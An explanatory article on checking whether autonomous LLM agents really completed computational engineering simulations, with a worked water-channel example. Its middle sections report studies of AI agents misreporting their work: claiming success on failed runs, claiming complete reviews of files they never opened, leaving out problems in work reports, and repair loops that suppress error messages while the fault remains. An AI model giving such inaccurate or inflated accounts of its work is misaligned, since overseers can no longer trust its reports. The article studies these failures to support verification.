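# Verifying self-reported success of autonomous LLM agents in computational engineering pipelines

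## What it means to say that an agent ran a simulation successfully

Engineers use computer simulation to predict how an object or a flow will behave, often before anything has been built. A simulation can estimate the drag on a car body, the temperature inside a furnace or the peak stress in a steel bracket. A program called a solver does the calculation, but most of the work is outside the solver. Someone has to describe the shape, materials, loads and numerical method in files that are consistent with one another, start the program, find out why it stopped, correct the files, and extract a number from a large amount of output.

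Since about 2024, researchers have been handing this work to agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as files, commands and solvers. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's commands and records what they return. At the end, the agent writes a completion claim, which states that the task is done, and its developers may combine many such claims into a success rate. The result is often a sentence like "the agent completed the pipeline with no failures and no human help". OpenFOAMGPT 2.0, a 2025 paper on a system for simulating fluid flow, makes a claim of this kind. Whether such a claim is true depends on what happened at each stage of the work.

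### From a request to a number

The pipeline is the whole chain from a problem description to a reported result. The NPARC Alliance's *CFD Analysis Process*, a guide on a NASA website, divides this chain into twelve steps for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing liquids and gases. For example, water with a viscosity μ of 0.001 Pa·s flows between two wide parallel plates that are L = 0.1 m long and H = 0.01 m apart. The pressure is ΔP = 0.008 Pa higher at the inlet than at the outlet. Someone asks an agent for the water's highest speed, which is the quantity of interest, the number the simulation is meant to compute.

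The work starts with the geometry and the mesh. The channel's geometry is a rectangle, but a real product's may be a design file with thousands of surfaces that someone must simplify. A solver cannot compute the speed at infinitely many points, so software divides the region into a mesh of small cells and the solver computes values for each one. In OpenFOAM, a free package that many published agents use, a text file lists the region's corners, the number of cells in each direction and a name for every boundary, and a command turns that file into a mesh. CFD Direct's *How do I run the OpenFOAM cavity tutorial?* walks through such files for a small box of fluid. An agent writes the same files, or copies them from a tutorial and edits them. Meshing has been a weak point. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, gave GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1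 four flows around obstacles. GPT-5.2 managed all four, but MiniMax-M2.1 made two meshes with no obstacle in them, and for a third it reused a tutorial mesh without moving the obstacle to where the task put it.

The next inputs are the governing equations and the boundary conditions. Water flow is governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the balance of mass and momentum in a fluid. The user usually sets these by choosing a solver program and a turbulence model rather than by writing them out. The channel needs no turbulence model because its Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to friction in the flow, is about 7, and channel flow stays smooth up to about a thousand. Boundary conditions give the values at the edges of the region, which here are zero speed at the plates, where the water sticks, and a known pressure at each open end. OpenFOAM's constant-density solvers take pressure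 divided by density, so for water at 1,000 kg/m³, an inlet pressure of 0.008 Pa is entered as 0.000008 m²/s². The file format would also accept the undivided value, 0.008.

The solver then starts from an initial guess and advances it in time or corrects it repeatedly. After each step it prints residuals, which measure how far the current values are from satisfying the equations on that mesh. The run has reached iterative convergence when the residuals have fallen below a chosen limit and the results have stopped changing. The user also chooses the end time, which depends on the physics as well as the available computing time. In the channel, water that starts from rest needs about 47 seconds to come within 1% of its final speed. Low residuals mean that the solver has found numbers that fit the equations it received, but they don't show whether the channel had the right height.

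Post-processing turns the stored values into the quantity of interest, in this case the largest speed on a cross-section. This step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a heated-fluid case in which the heat flows appeared to be out of balance when heat flux was recorded only every 50 seconds. Over the same interval, the imbalance was 1.6% with one record in fifty and 0.6% with a record every second.

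The same chain exists outside fluid flow. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026), a group of agents inferred the shape and material of a steel L-bracket from a photograph, built a mesh of 171,504 points and ran seven stress analyses. They then wrote a report in which they concluded that the bracket would fail and proposed a redesign. The whole process took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

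### Write, run, read the error, repeat

Agents rarely get all of these files right on the first attempt, and the usual design does not require them to. The review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes how the agent looks up similar existing cases, writes a configuration, runs the solver, and uses the feedback to diagnose problems and revise.

An early version is *OpenFOAMGPT* (Pandey, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which the harness checks the solver's error logs. If it detects a failure, it appends the error to the original request and the model tries again; otherwise the workflow ends as a success. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and a searchable library of tutorials, the agent needed two rounds for the box of fluid and ten for a column of particles.

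Xiao and colleagues publish the full instructions for a later agent of this type. The agent must find the closest tutorial, copy it, change as little as possible and run every stage in order. If a stage fails, it must find the first error in the log ("not downstream noise"), apply the smallest correct fix, rerun from the right stage, and repeat until the solver reaches the required end time. One run stopped because a settings file named a type of gas mixture that the installed version of OpenFOAM did not support. The log listed the supported option, and the agent switched to it. On nine tasks close to existing tutorials, these instructions, with the same model, raised the number of runs that reached the end time from four to nine.

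That is a real gain, but the rule for stopping matters as much as the rule for repairing. In the last step of those instructions, "Validate completion", the agent confirms the end time, lists the output folders and summarizes the results if the user wants a summary. The NPARC Alliance's list also includes comparing the results with theory, experiment or other computations, then repeating the process with a different mesh, different models and different starting conditions to see how much the answer changes. An agent that stops when the errors stop skips these checks. The loop handles faults that produce a message well, but a missing obstacle doesn't produce one. Stronger LLMs have since appeared and make fewer such mistakes, but the loop still tests for the same things.

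In Yin and colleagues' system, a failed numerical or physical check sends the agent back to the earliest stage at fault. The harness then discards every later result that depended on that stage, so that old output is not used as evidence that the repaired case succeeded.

### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

Engineers judge simulations by verification and validation, terms that long predate LLM agents. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a short course from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines verification as establishing the mathematical correctness and numerical accuracy of a computed result. Validation compares the model with real-world measurements, for a stated use. The NPARC Alliance describes verification as "solving the equations right", and the corresponding phrase for validation is "solving the right equations".

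Verification has two parts. Code verification tests whether a program implements its equations correctly by running it on a problem with a known answer, using finer and finer meshes, and checking that the error shrinks. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result, usually without a known exact answer to compare it with. When an agent uses an established solver, the solver's developers have already done much of the code verification, but each new run still needs its own solution verification.

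The channel is useful because its exact answer is known. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Flow Between Parallel Plates*, gives the derivation. Assume that the flow is steady, that the water moves only along the channel, and that its speed u depends only on the height y above the lower plate. No parcel of water then accelerates, so pressure and friction balance everywhere, and the Navier–Stokes equations reduce to

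d²u/dy² = −ΔP/(μL).

Integrating twice, with u = 0 at both plates, gives a parabola:

u(y) = ΔP·y(H − y)/(2μL).

The speed is highest halfway between the plates, at y = H/2, where it equals ΔP·H²/(8μL). With the numbers above, that is 0.008 × 0.0001 / (8 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 0.001 m/s, or one millimetre per second. The mean speed is two thirds of the peak, about 0.00067 m/s, so each metre of channel width carries about 6.7 millilitres of water per second.

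In *Poiseuille Flow Between Parallel Plates*, Caplow compared a commercial solver's results with theory for air flowing between plates one centimetre apart. With 20 cells across the gap, the solver computed a pressure gradient of 0.328 Pa/m (0.324 in theory) and a peak speed of 0.224 m/s (0.225 in theory). Caplow counted this as a check on both the program and whether its user was operating it correctly, and the second is what is in doubt when the user is an agent.

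Validation would require measuring the speed of real water in a real channel. A success rate tends to hide the limits of validation. The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* explains that researchers can validate a code only for a range of problems with experimental data, not as a whole. The accuracy needed also depends on the purpose. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation*, a rough picture of a flow requires little accuracy, the difference between two designs requires more, and an absolute value requires the most.

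Verification and validation don't quite cover the most common worry about an agent, which is that its input files may not describe the problem the user posed. A verified solver, with equations that experiments support, can still produce a precise answer for a channel of the wrong height.

### Five claims in one sentence

"The agent completed the pipeline with no failures and no human help" therefore asserts at least five things:

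1. The agent carried out the steps that it reports.
2. The software ran to the end.
3. The run solved the requested problem accurately.
4. No person intervened.
5. It would happen again.

Evidence that the agent carried out the steps has to come from outside its own account, since that account is being tested. The sources are the harness's record of commands and replies, and the artefacts, which are the files a run leaves behind. In the channel example, a language model could use the formula for the parabola to report the correct 0.001 m/s without ever starting a solver. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, checked 140 simulations of fuel injectors against the job states on the computing cluster, the final lines of the solver logs, the expected output files and the case numbers in the summary tables. Evidence can also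 be missing for work that did take place. In one shallow-water case from Yin and colleagues, the solver reached its end time, but the checking software could not find the lines that reported the time because they were indented. Their scheme allows for this by recording each criterion as pass, fail or unknown, and only a pass counts.

An execution check tests whether the software ran to the end by looking for errors and for the required end point. It needs to look for both, because a run can stop early without producing an error. Yin and colleagues describe a case in which the task prescribed 500 iterations, but the solver exited normally after 145 because the agent had copied a tutorial that contained a rule for stopping early.

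Most of the gap between a completed simulation and a successful one is in accuracy. Checking accuracy requires comparing the input files with the request, then running an acceptance check, which tests whether the result meets stated numerical and physical requirements. Yin and colleagues tested four agent systems, all using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the 126 tasks of the FoamBench benchmark. They scored execution, numerical soundness and the quantity of interest separately.

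| System | Ran to completion | Numerically sound | Quantity of interest acceptable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |

EasyFoam, the study's own system, completed 98% of the tasks and gave acceptable results on 41%. Foam-Agent completed many more tasks than ChatCFD but gave acceptable results on far fewer, so ranking the two by completion would have put them in the wrong order. Doubling the tolerances helped the three rival systems only modestly, which suggests that strict tolerances don't explain most of their failures. All of these figures could well change with a different language model. The reference answers came from other simulations, so a pass is evidence of agreement with a competent set-up but does not validate the simulation against physical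 measurements.

Showing that an agent worked without human help requires a record of everything people did after setting the task. An intervention is any such act that changes what the agent does or which result its developers report, and definitions of autonomy vary in how much intervention they allow. Wilke defines autonomy as no human intervention at intermediate steps, but still requires a professional engineer to sign off the final report. In their assessment of coding agents, Xiao and colleagues ran each task once from its first prompt with no corrections, but disclosed that people had guided the agent through several rounds of prompts to refine some of the meshes. In the injector study, engineers reviewed the first three geometries closely before the agent's scripts handled the other 137. The study completed 140 simulations, but it would be incorrect to say that all 140 were done without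 human help.

Only repetition can support the claim that an agent would succeed again. A replay tests the saved input files by running them through the solver again without the agent, while a re-run tests the agent by giving it the same task afresh. A language model can produce different files each time, and the service behind it can change. Pandey and colleagues noted that performance fluctuated over time and advised monitoring for critical uses. In a partial test of repeatability, the injector study, Xiao and colleagues gave the reviewed case files to four different models, one run each. All four succeeded, with between 56 and 145 tool calls. The written procedure evidently carried over from one model to another, but a single run per model does not show how often any of them would fail.

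## How accurately agents report their own work

An agent's claim that it finished a task is the easiest evidence to get that it did, and often the only evidence a reader has. In 2026, several groups compared such claims with what agents had done, mostly in software development and customer service rather than engineering simulation. Their studies also measure different things. Whether an agent describes its work truthfully is separate from whether its answer is correct.

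### Claimed success and verified success

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) is the closest match to a simulation pipeline. It set agents 35 tasks, each pairing an analysis tool with an open-source program. The agent had to install the tool, build the program, run the tool on it and produce results about that program. The researchers built a working reference set-up for every task, reran the agents' set-ups, and compared the outputs with the reference.

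| Agent design | Success reported by the agent | Success confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 78% | 10% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 97% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | 57% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 91% | 79% |

These figures are averages over four language models, and some of the individual gaps are wider. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose coding agent, reported success on every task when it ran on the small model GPT-5-nano, but the manual check confirmed success on 9% of them. Agents often stopped too early, for example after the tool had printed its version number or analysed a toy file instead of the target program.

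ExecutionAgent's reported and confirmed success rates match on average, but its claims weren't necessarily accurate. With GPT-5-nano, it reported success on 30% of tasks, while the manual check found success on 40%. Small differences in the table mean little, because the reported rates are averages over three runs that varied widely and the researchers checked only one run by hand. Agents also sometimes failed to recognise a success. Mini-SWE-Agent once analysed curl correctly, then treated the run as a failure because of an out-of-date status message.

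AnalysisAgent, the study's own design, checks each completion claim with a separate call to the same language model, which receives the evidence but not the agent's reasoning. With Gemini-3-Flash, the agent reported 97% success and the manual check confirmed 94%. With GPT-5-nano, the agent reported 77% and the manual check confirmed 54%, so a weak model accepted many failures as successes even when it had evidence to examine.

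Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how many failed runs ended in a false success. Some of the runs came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the system. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for phrases that claim completion or admit failure, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels. False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. They made up 75.8% of failures in AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated personal apps.

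All of these figures are shares of failed runs, and the shares of all runs are much smaller. The 616 false successes in tau2-bench are about 6% of its runs, with rates of roughly 10% in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecom. A user who receives a completion claim needs to know what share of such claims are false. In tau2-bench, that share would be about 7% if every successful run also ended with a claim. The AppWorld figure doesn't allow a similar estimate because Advani's sample there contains no successful runs. That sample also covers only two agent designs and older models such as GPT-4o, and it leaves out runs in which the agent recorded no final status.

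The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks could also check the state of the system, and agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain, had only 15 false successes, and differed from the other domains in other ways too. False successes also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

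### Work that agents report but did not do

A final database state can show that a task failed, but not whether the agent did the work it described. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested this directly with OverclaimBench, which gave agents five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a team's task backlog. Each job had between 100 and 519 files, which fit in the context window of every proprietary model in the study. The prompt asked the agent to state what its review had covered. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs, leaving 1,140 runs.

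The test for whether an agent had looked at a file was lenient. A file counted as "touched" if the output of one of the agent's tools included a single line found nowhere else in the collection, however long the file was. Seeing only the file's name did not count. Anything read by a subagent, a helper to which the agent had delegated part of the job, also counted as read by the agent.

Each run then received one of four verdicts:

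- **All files touched:** 366 runs (32.1%).
- **Admission:** the agent missed files and disclosed that its coverage was partial, in 152 runs (13.3%).
- **Omission:** the agent missed files and did not mention the gap, in 213 runs (18.7%).
- **Overclaim:** the agent missed files but explicitly claimed a complete review, in 409 runs (35.9%).

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. By that definition, 80.4% of these incomplete reviews were misleading, or 55% of all runs. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

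Omissions can be harder to spot because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and a model can compile a file without reading it.

The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. Much of the difference comes from what the agents didn't read. When all the lines needed to recognise a defect had appeared in an agent's tool output, the agent reported it 83% of the time; otherwise, it reported it 2% of the time. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more defects (76.8%), although their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The higher rate is partly because many of those runs were in the proof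 review, where the defects were hard to find.

Agents required to use subagents completed more reviews, but their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often. A further 1,200 runs either required or prohibited subagents. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 when subagents were prohibited to 195 of 600 when they were required, while the misleading share of those reviews rose from 81% to 94%. As a share of all runs, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31%.

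Measuring coverage required only counting, but another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge which of the three verdicts fit each incomplete review. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of cases, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right. The jobs were deliberately demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages describe long, tedious reviews rather than a general rate of dishonesty.

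### What ordinary work reports get wrong and leave out

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real use instead of set tasks. They sampled 435 reports from logged sessions between software developers and coding agents, and compared each claim with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and more than one in 100 of those.

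Overstated success accounted for 69% of a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Often the agent had done real work but concluded more than the work supported. One agent rebuilt a software plugin, tested it with a stand-in for its host program, and reported that it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, but its health check had tested the previous version. Both mistakes have close equivalents in simulation, where an agent may treat a finished solver run as proof of a correct drag value, or quote a result from before the last mesh change.

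The developers in these sessions had opted in to logging and worked on public projects, so the 37% may not hold elsewhere. The 69% depends on what users noticed, and users can more easily spot a false claim that something works than a wrong explanation of why it works.

A report can also be accurate and still leave out what a supervisor needs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, turned facts from the records of 37 programming tasks into 4,799 questions about what had happened and put them to a language model. The model answered 52.0% correctly with the agent's reports alone, 73.6% with the text that had scrolled past on the terminal, and 92.7% with the full record. For 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap in accuracy between the reports and the full record was still 34.8 percentage points at the end.

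Some gap is expected, since a report that included everything would be as long as the log. But the gap was about as large, 36 points, for questions that two different models both labelled relevant to a supervisor's decisions. One agent working on the web framework Django realised that a password change could cause a server error on a user's other device, but left this out of its progress reports. More often, agents mentioned the event but gave too little detail to be useful. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the lost information to this. The tasks were not a random sample and included too few hard ones, and one model did most of the question-writing, answering and grading. A separate pipeline built on DeepSeek's model found a similar gap of 39.8 points on the same runs.

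### Asking another model to check

Reading full logs is slow, so a second language model could instead read the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

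The judges seem to have responded to tone. When Advani asked them to compare false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, they usually rated the false successes as more complete. On AppWorld, where there was no closing message, they tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of completion. The best score was only 0.54 even after they were told that read-only actions cannot complete a task that requires changes.

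Advani trained much simpler classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, using runs whose outcomes were known. They did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. Unlike the judges, they had hundreds of labelled examples from the same setting, from which they could learn how agents there tend to write when they falsely claim success. Their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. An engineer would therefore need a collection of known failures from a similar pipeline before using one. The AppWorld classifier's score of 0.95 is higher but less useful, because it measures how well the classifier separated false successes from admitted failures, which the agent's own status message already does.

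The classifiers are also better at choosing runs for a person to review than at deciding whether a run succeeded. When one flagged the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. Advani contrasts this with 13% for the best judge, though the comparison looks uneven because nearly half of the relevant runs in the judges' test set were false successes. Flagging 10% of those runs could have caught at most about a fifth of the false successes.

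Language models can find many of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports. Yang and colleagues gave the newer GPT-6 Astra both the agent's report and the records of the work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When instructed to check each claim against the records, using the types of error Yang and colleagues had identified, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two studies differ in model, task and scoring, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from a stronger model and how much from checking claim by claim. A model that compares a report with a log can only catch errors that the log reveals.

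### Why agents overclaim

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of completion. Developers train agents partly by having people or software score their work. If a scorer can't tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, training favours convincing reports, and an agent that admits to a gap may score lower. Smyth and colleagues also describe how the problem can arise when the scorer makes no mistakes. If training tasks are so easy that the agent always does the work it reports, nothing in training separates the habit of finishing from the habit of claiming to have finished. The agent can then claim to have finished a long or tedious job when it hasn't.

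Some evidence supports the explanation that models make false claims about their work because training rewards attempts that look successful. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded such attempts. They also cite experiments by Højmark and others suggesting that this kind of training makes models more sensitive to what they predict a grader will reward. But Smyth and colleagues did not test the explanation themselves, and Yang and colleagues also treat it as a hypothesis. OpenAI later reported reducing such claims in o3's successor, GPT-5, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. That could mean the training doesn't carry over to long reviews, or that the false claims also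 have other causes.

Agents may simply report what they expect to have happened, without going back to the record. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that every step was justified, apparently because it was describing the proof it expected to see. Advani found something similar in the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

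When Xu and colleagues put their questions to the agents themselves, using a copy of each session, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. They could recall what had happened when asked, but much of it was missing from their reports. This fits the idea that agents don't consult the record when they write, though it would also fit an agent that has learned to leave out bad news. The best evidence would come from making agents look before they report. In computer-aided design, *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) found that parts wrongly reported as finished fell from 14.1% to 3.2% of attempts when agents had to see measurements before claiming success. Checking therefore helps, whatever role training plays in the failure to check.

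### What may carry over to simulation

None of these percentages applies directly to an agent that runs a flow solver. A single simulation offers fewer chances to skip work than a review of 500 files. The risk of skipped work is probably greater in long, repetitive jobs, such as a sweep over a hundred designs or a repeat of every case on a finer mesh. Solver logs make some claims easy to check, including whether the run reached its end time. Accuracy is harder to check because there is usually no database with the correct drag coefficient. The FoamBench comparison described earlier doesn't show how honest such agents are, because it scored their results and not what they said about those results.

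The nearest evidence comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026). In that study, agents wrote code for the finite element method, which calculates stresses in a body by dividing it into small pieces, and they could run and test the code before submitting it. The researchers examined 249 runs in which the submitted code failed an independent evaluation. In 73% of them, the agent's tests had covered too little, and in 70% the agent had relied on generic consistency checks. Such checks are weak because a wrong result can pass them. In the water channel from the previous section, for example, as much water leaves as enters whether or not its height is right.

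In 28.5% of the runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code. For example, an agent might forget to divide the channel's inlet pressure by the density of water, both in its simulation and when it works out the expected speed by hand. Both calculations would give one metre per second, a thousand times too fast, and the agent could truthfully report that its simulation agrees with theory. When Hamdi and colleagues had models write tests without running anything, the model that was best at writing the code was not the best at testing it. Its tests accepted correct code and rejected known faulty versions only half the time, compared with 83% for the best tester.

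## How a failed step becomes a reported success

An agent can describe its records accurately and still be wrong about whether a simulation succeeded. The scripts around the solver may drop an error before the agent sees it, or the agent may see the error and change the simulation case in a way that removes the message but leaves the fault.

### Errors that scripts lose

Agents write much of the code that carries results from one stage of a pipeline to the next. In Python, a failed operation raises an exception, which stops the program unless the code catches it. Code that catches every exception and substitutes a default value keeps going whatever happens:

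```python
try:
    peak_speed = read_peak("results/centreline.csv")
except Exception:
    peak_speed = 0.001
```

If the solver crashed and never wrote the file, this code still reports 0.001 m/s, which is the right answer for the water channel. A default of zero is no safer. In a search for the car body with the least drag, a crashed run with a default drag of zero would rank as the best design.

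A check can also pass an undefined result. Floating-point arithmetic represents such results as NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A check written as "fail if the error is above 1%" therefore passes NaN, while "pass only if the error is below 1%" rejects it.

Shell scripts, which run one program after another, lose errors differently. Every program returns an exit code when it ends, and zero means success. These three lines build a mesh, run a solver while copying its output to a log, and print a message:

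```sh
blockMesh > log.blockMesh
simpleFoam | tee log.simpleFoam
echo "Simulation complete"
```

By default, the shell continues after a failed command, so the solver starts even if meshing failed. The second line's exit code comes from `tee`, the copying program, and the whole script's comes from `echo`, so the script returns zero even if both the mesher and the solver failed. In Bash, `set -e` and `set -o pipefail` would stop it at the first failure.

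Human-written scripts often omit checks between steps, and agents learn from them. The example script in *CFD*, a page of notes on OpenFOAM (waipangsze, 2024), runs six programs in a row without testing any exit code. One of them checks the mesh, but the script never reads the log containing the result. Debian's *foamRunTutorials*, a script that runs OpenFOAM's tutorial cases, also calls the mesher and then the solver with no test in between. If the mesher fails while an earlier mesh is still in the folder, the solver can run on the old mesh and finish normally.

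### Stages that did not run

OpenFOAM's tutorials start most programs through a shell function, `runApplication`, which saves each program's output in a log file. As waipangsze notes, an existing log stops the program from running again. For a solver called simpleFoam, the logic amounts to this:

```sh
if [ -f log.simpleFoam ]; then
    echo "simpleFoam already run: remove log file to re-run"
else
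    simpleFoam > log.simpleFoam 2>&1
fi
```

The branch that skips the step ends with a successful `echo`, so it returns zero. This is convenient for a person restarting a long batch of tutorials, but an agent's work is largely rerunning the same case after a change.

Suppose an agent runs the water channel simulation with the wrong pressure, then corrects the pressure and restarts the script without deleting the logs. The script skips every stage because the logs already exist. The old log still ends normally, and the results folder still contains the old speed. The agent then reports that speed as the corrected one.

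In a mesh study, an agent that doubles the number of cells and reruns the script without deleting the old output gets the old answer back, identical to the last digit. This result can be mistaken for strong evidence that the original mesh was fine enough. A real change of mesh nearly always alters the last few digits, so exact agreement is a reason to check the times on the log files. The tutorials include an `Allclean` script that deletes old output, and running each attempt in a fresh folder also avoids the problem.

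A solver's restart setting can also make it exit normally without taking any steps. This happens when the solver is set to continue from the latest saved time and that is already the end time.

### Repairs that remove the message

Agents are usually instructed to keep repairing the errors they see until the run finishes. Xiao and colleagues gave their OpenFOAM agent a "non-negotiable" rule to "fix errors until it runs cleanly". Nine tutorial-like runs reached the end time under these instructions, and seven of them produced flow fields close to the reference solution, with a normalised mean squared error below 0.1.

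*IteraSim RAG* (2026) gives its repair agent a similar goal. The researchers deliberately broke two simple flow cases and asked the agent to correct each fault so that the case "runs to endTime".

Developers have good reason to keep such loops. In *SwarmFoam* (2026), a multi-agent system for OpenFOAM, removing the error-correction loop cut the pass rate by 60%. The weakness is in the rule for stopping. When a flow solver diverges, many edits can make it finish:

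- a coarser mesh, which leaves out small features of the flow
- a cruder numerical scheme or a higher viscosity, which damps the flow
- a looser tolerance, which lets the solver stop earlier
- a simpler model, without the turbulence, heat or chemistry that caused the trouble

Engineers also make some of these edits, for instance to get a rough first solution before they restore the full settings, but a loop that stops at the first clean exit never restores those settings.

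A wrong answer may also look right in the number that someone checks. With only two cells across the gap of the water channel, a standard finite-volume scheme gives exactly the correct peak speed, 0.001 m/s, but a flow rate that is 50% too high. With 20 cells, the flow rate is 0.5% too high.

Allowing an agent more repair attempts can increase the number of undetected wrong results. Suppose, hypothetically, that each attempt has a 20% chance of fixing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it, and a 70% chance of leaving the error message in place. After one attempt, 20% of cases are right, 10% finish with a wrong result, and 70% still show an error. If the agent keeps trying until every case finishes, the completion rate rises from 30% to 100%, but only about 67% of cases are right and the other 33% are wrong. A check that caught 80% of the hidden faults and sent the agent back to work would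 reduce the undetected wrong results to about 9% of cases.

*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a system for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. In one case it reports, the solver had printed warnings about events, the instructions that trigger actions during a run. The LLM rewrote the whole input file, and the warnings disappeared. However, the new file also lacked the event that drove the solver, so the solver exited without taking a time step.

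The developers responded by limiting what a repair may change. The system now starts from the existing file, applies a predefined correction where one exists, and otherwise uses the model to make a local edit. It keeps an edit only if the file still contains the required structure and physics. It doesn't try the same edit twice for the same failure, and passes unresolved failures to a person once the retries run out.

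*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) gives its agent a similar rule in words, that a repair must not change anything the user specified, such as the size of the region, the speed or the temperature. This rule protects the stated problem, but users rarely specify the mesh, numerical scheme or tolerances, where a fault is easiest to hide.

A better test is to compare the files before and after the repair. When the checking software misread indented time lines in a solver log, the agent system built by Yin and colleagues corrected its log reader and ran the case again. The repair record includes hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) for the case inputs and the mesh. The hashes stayed the same, which showed that the repair had not changed the simulation.

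Errors that produce no message, such as a mesh with the obstacle missing, never enter the error-correction loop. The instructions from Xiao and colleagues required every mesh to pass OpenFOAM's mesh checker, but the checker tests the quality of the cells, so a mesh of an empty rectangle can still pass.

### A pressure a thousand times too large

The water channel shows how a single wrong number can get through. OpenFOAM's constant-density solvers take the viscosity, like the pressure, divided by density: ν = μ/ρ, which is 0.000001 m²/s for this water. In those terms, the peak speed is

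u_max = (ΔP/ρ)·H²/(8νL).

The correct entry, 0.000008 m²/s², gives 0.001 m/s. If the agent enters the pressure in pascals, 0.008, the formula gives 1 m/s. The relevant lines of the pressure file would be:

```
dimensions  [0 2 -2 0 0 0 0];                      // m²/s²
inlet   { type fixedValue; value uniform 0.008; }  // should be 0.000008
outlet  { type fixedValue; value uniform 0; }
```

The first line gives the units as powers of the kilogram, metre, second and so on. OpenFOAM checks that these units fit the equations, but it can't check whether the number is expressed in those units.

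A repair loop could create this mistake. Suppose the agent first writes 0.008 with the units of pascals, `[1 -1 -2 0 0 0 0]`. That describes the pressure correctly, but the solver requires different units and stops with an error. The smallest edit that clears the error changes the units but not the number. The case then runs, and its answer is a thousand times too large.

The wrong pressure can also cause a crash. If it drives the water at a metre per second instead of a millimetre per second, a time step chosen for the slower flow may be far too long, and a time-stepping solver can diverge. An agent could clear that error too, by shortening the step or switching to a steady-state solver, without checking the pressure.

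| Check | Outcome with the wrong pressure |
|---|---|
| Exit code and end time | Passes |
| Residuals | Passes |
| As much water leaves as enters | Passes |
| Mean speed is two thirds of the peak | Passes |
| A finer mesh gives the same answer | Passes, with 1 m/s both times |
| Replay of the saved files | Passes |
| Search of the input file for the requested value, 0.008 | Passes |
| Hand calculation from the original request | Fails: expected 0.001 m/s |
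| Reynolds number from the computed speed | Fails: about 6,700 instead of 7 |
| Friction on the plates against the pressure force, in newtons | Fails: 1,000 times too large |

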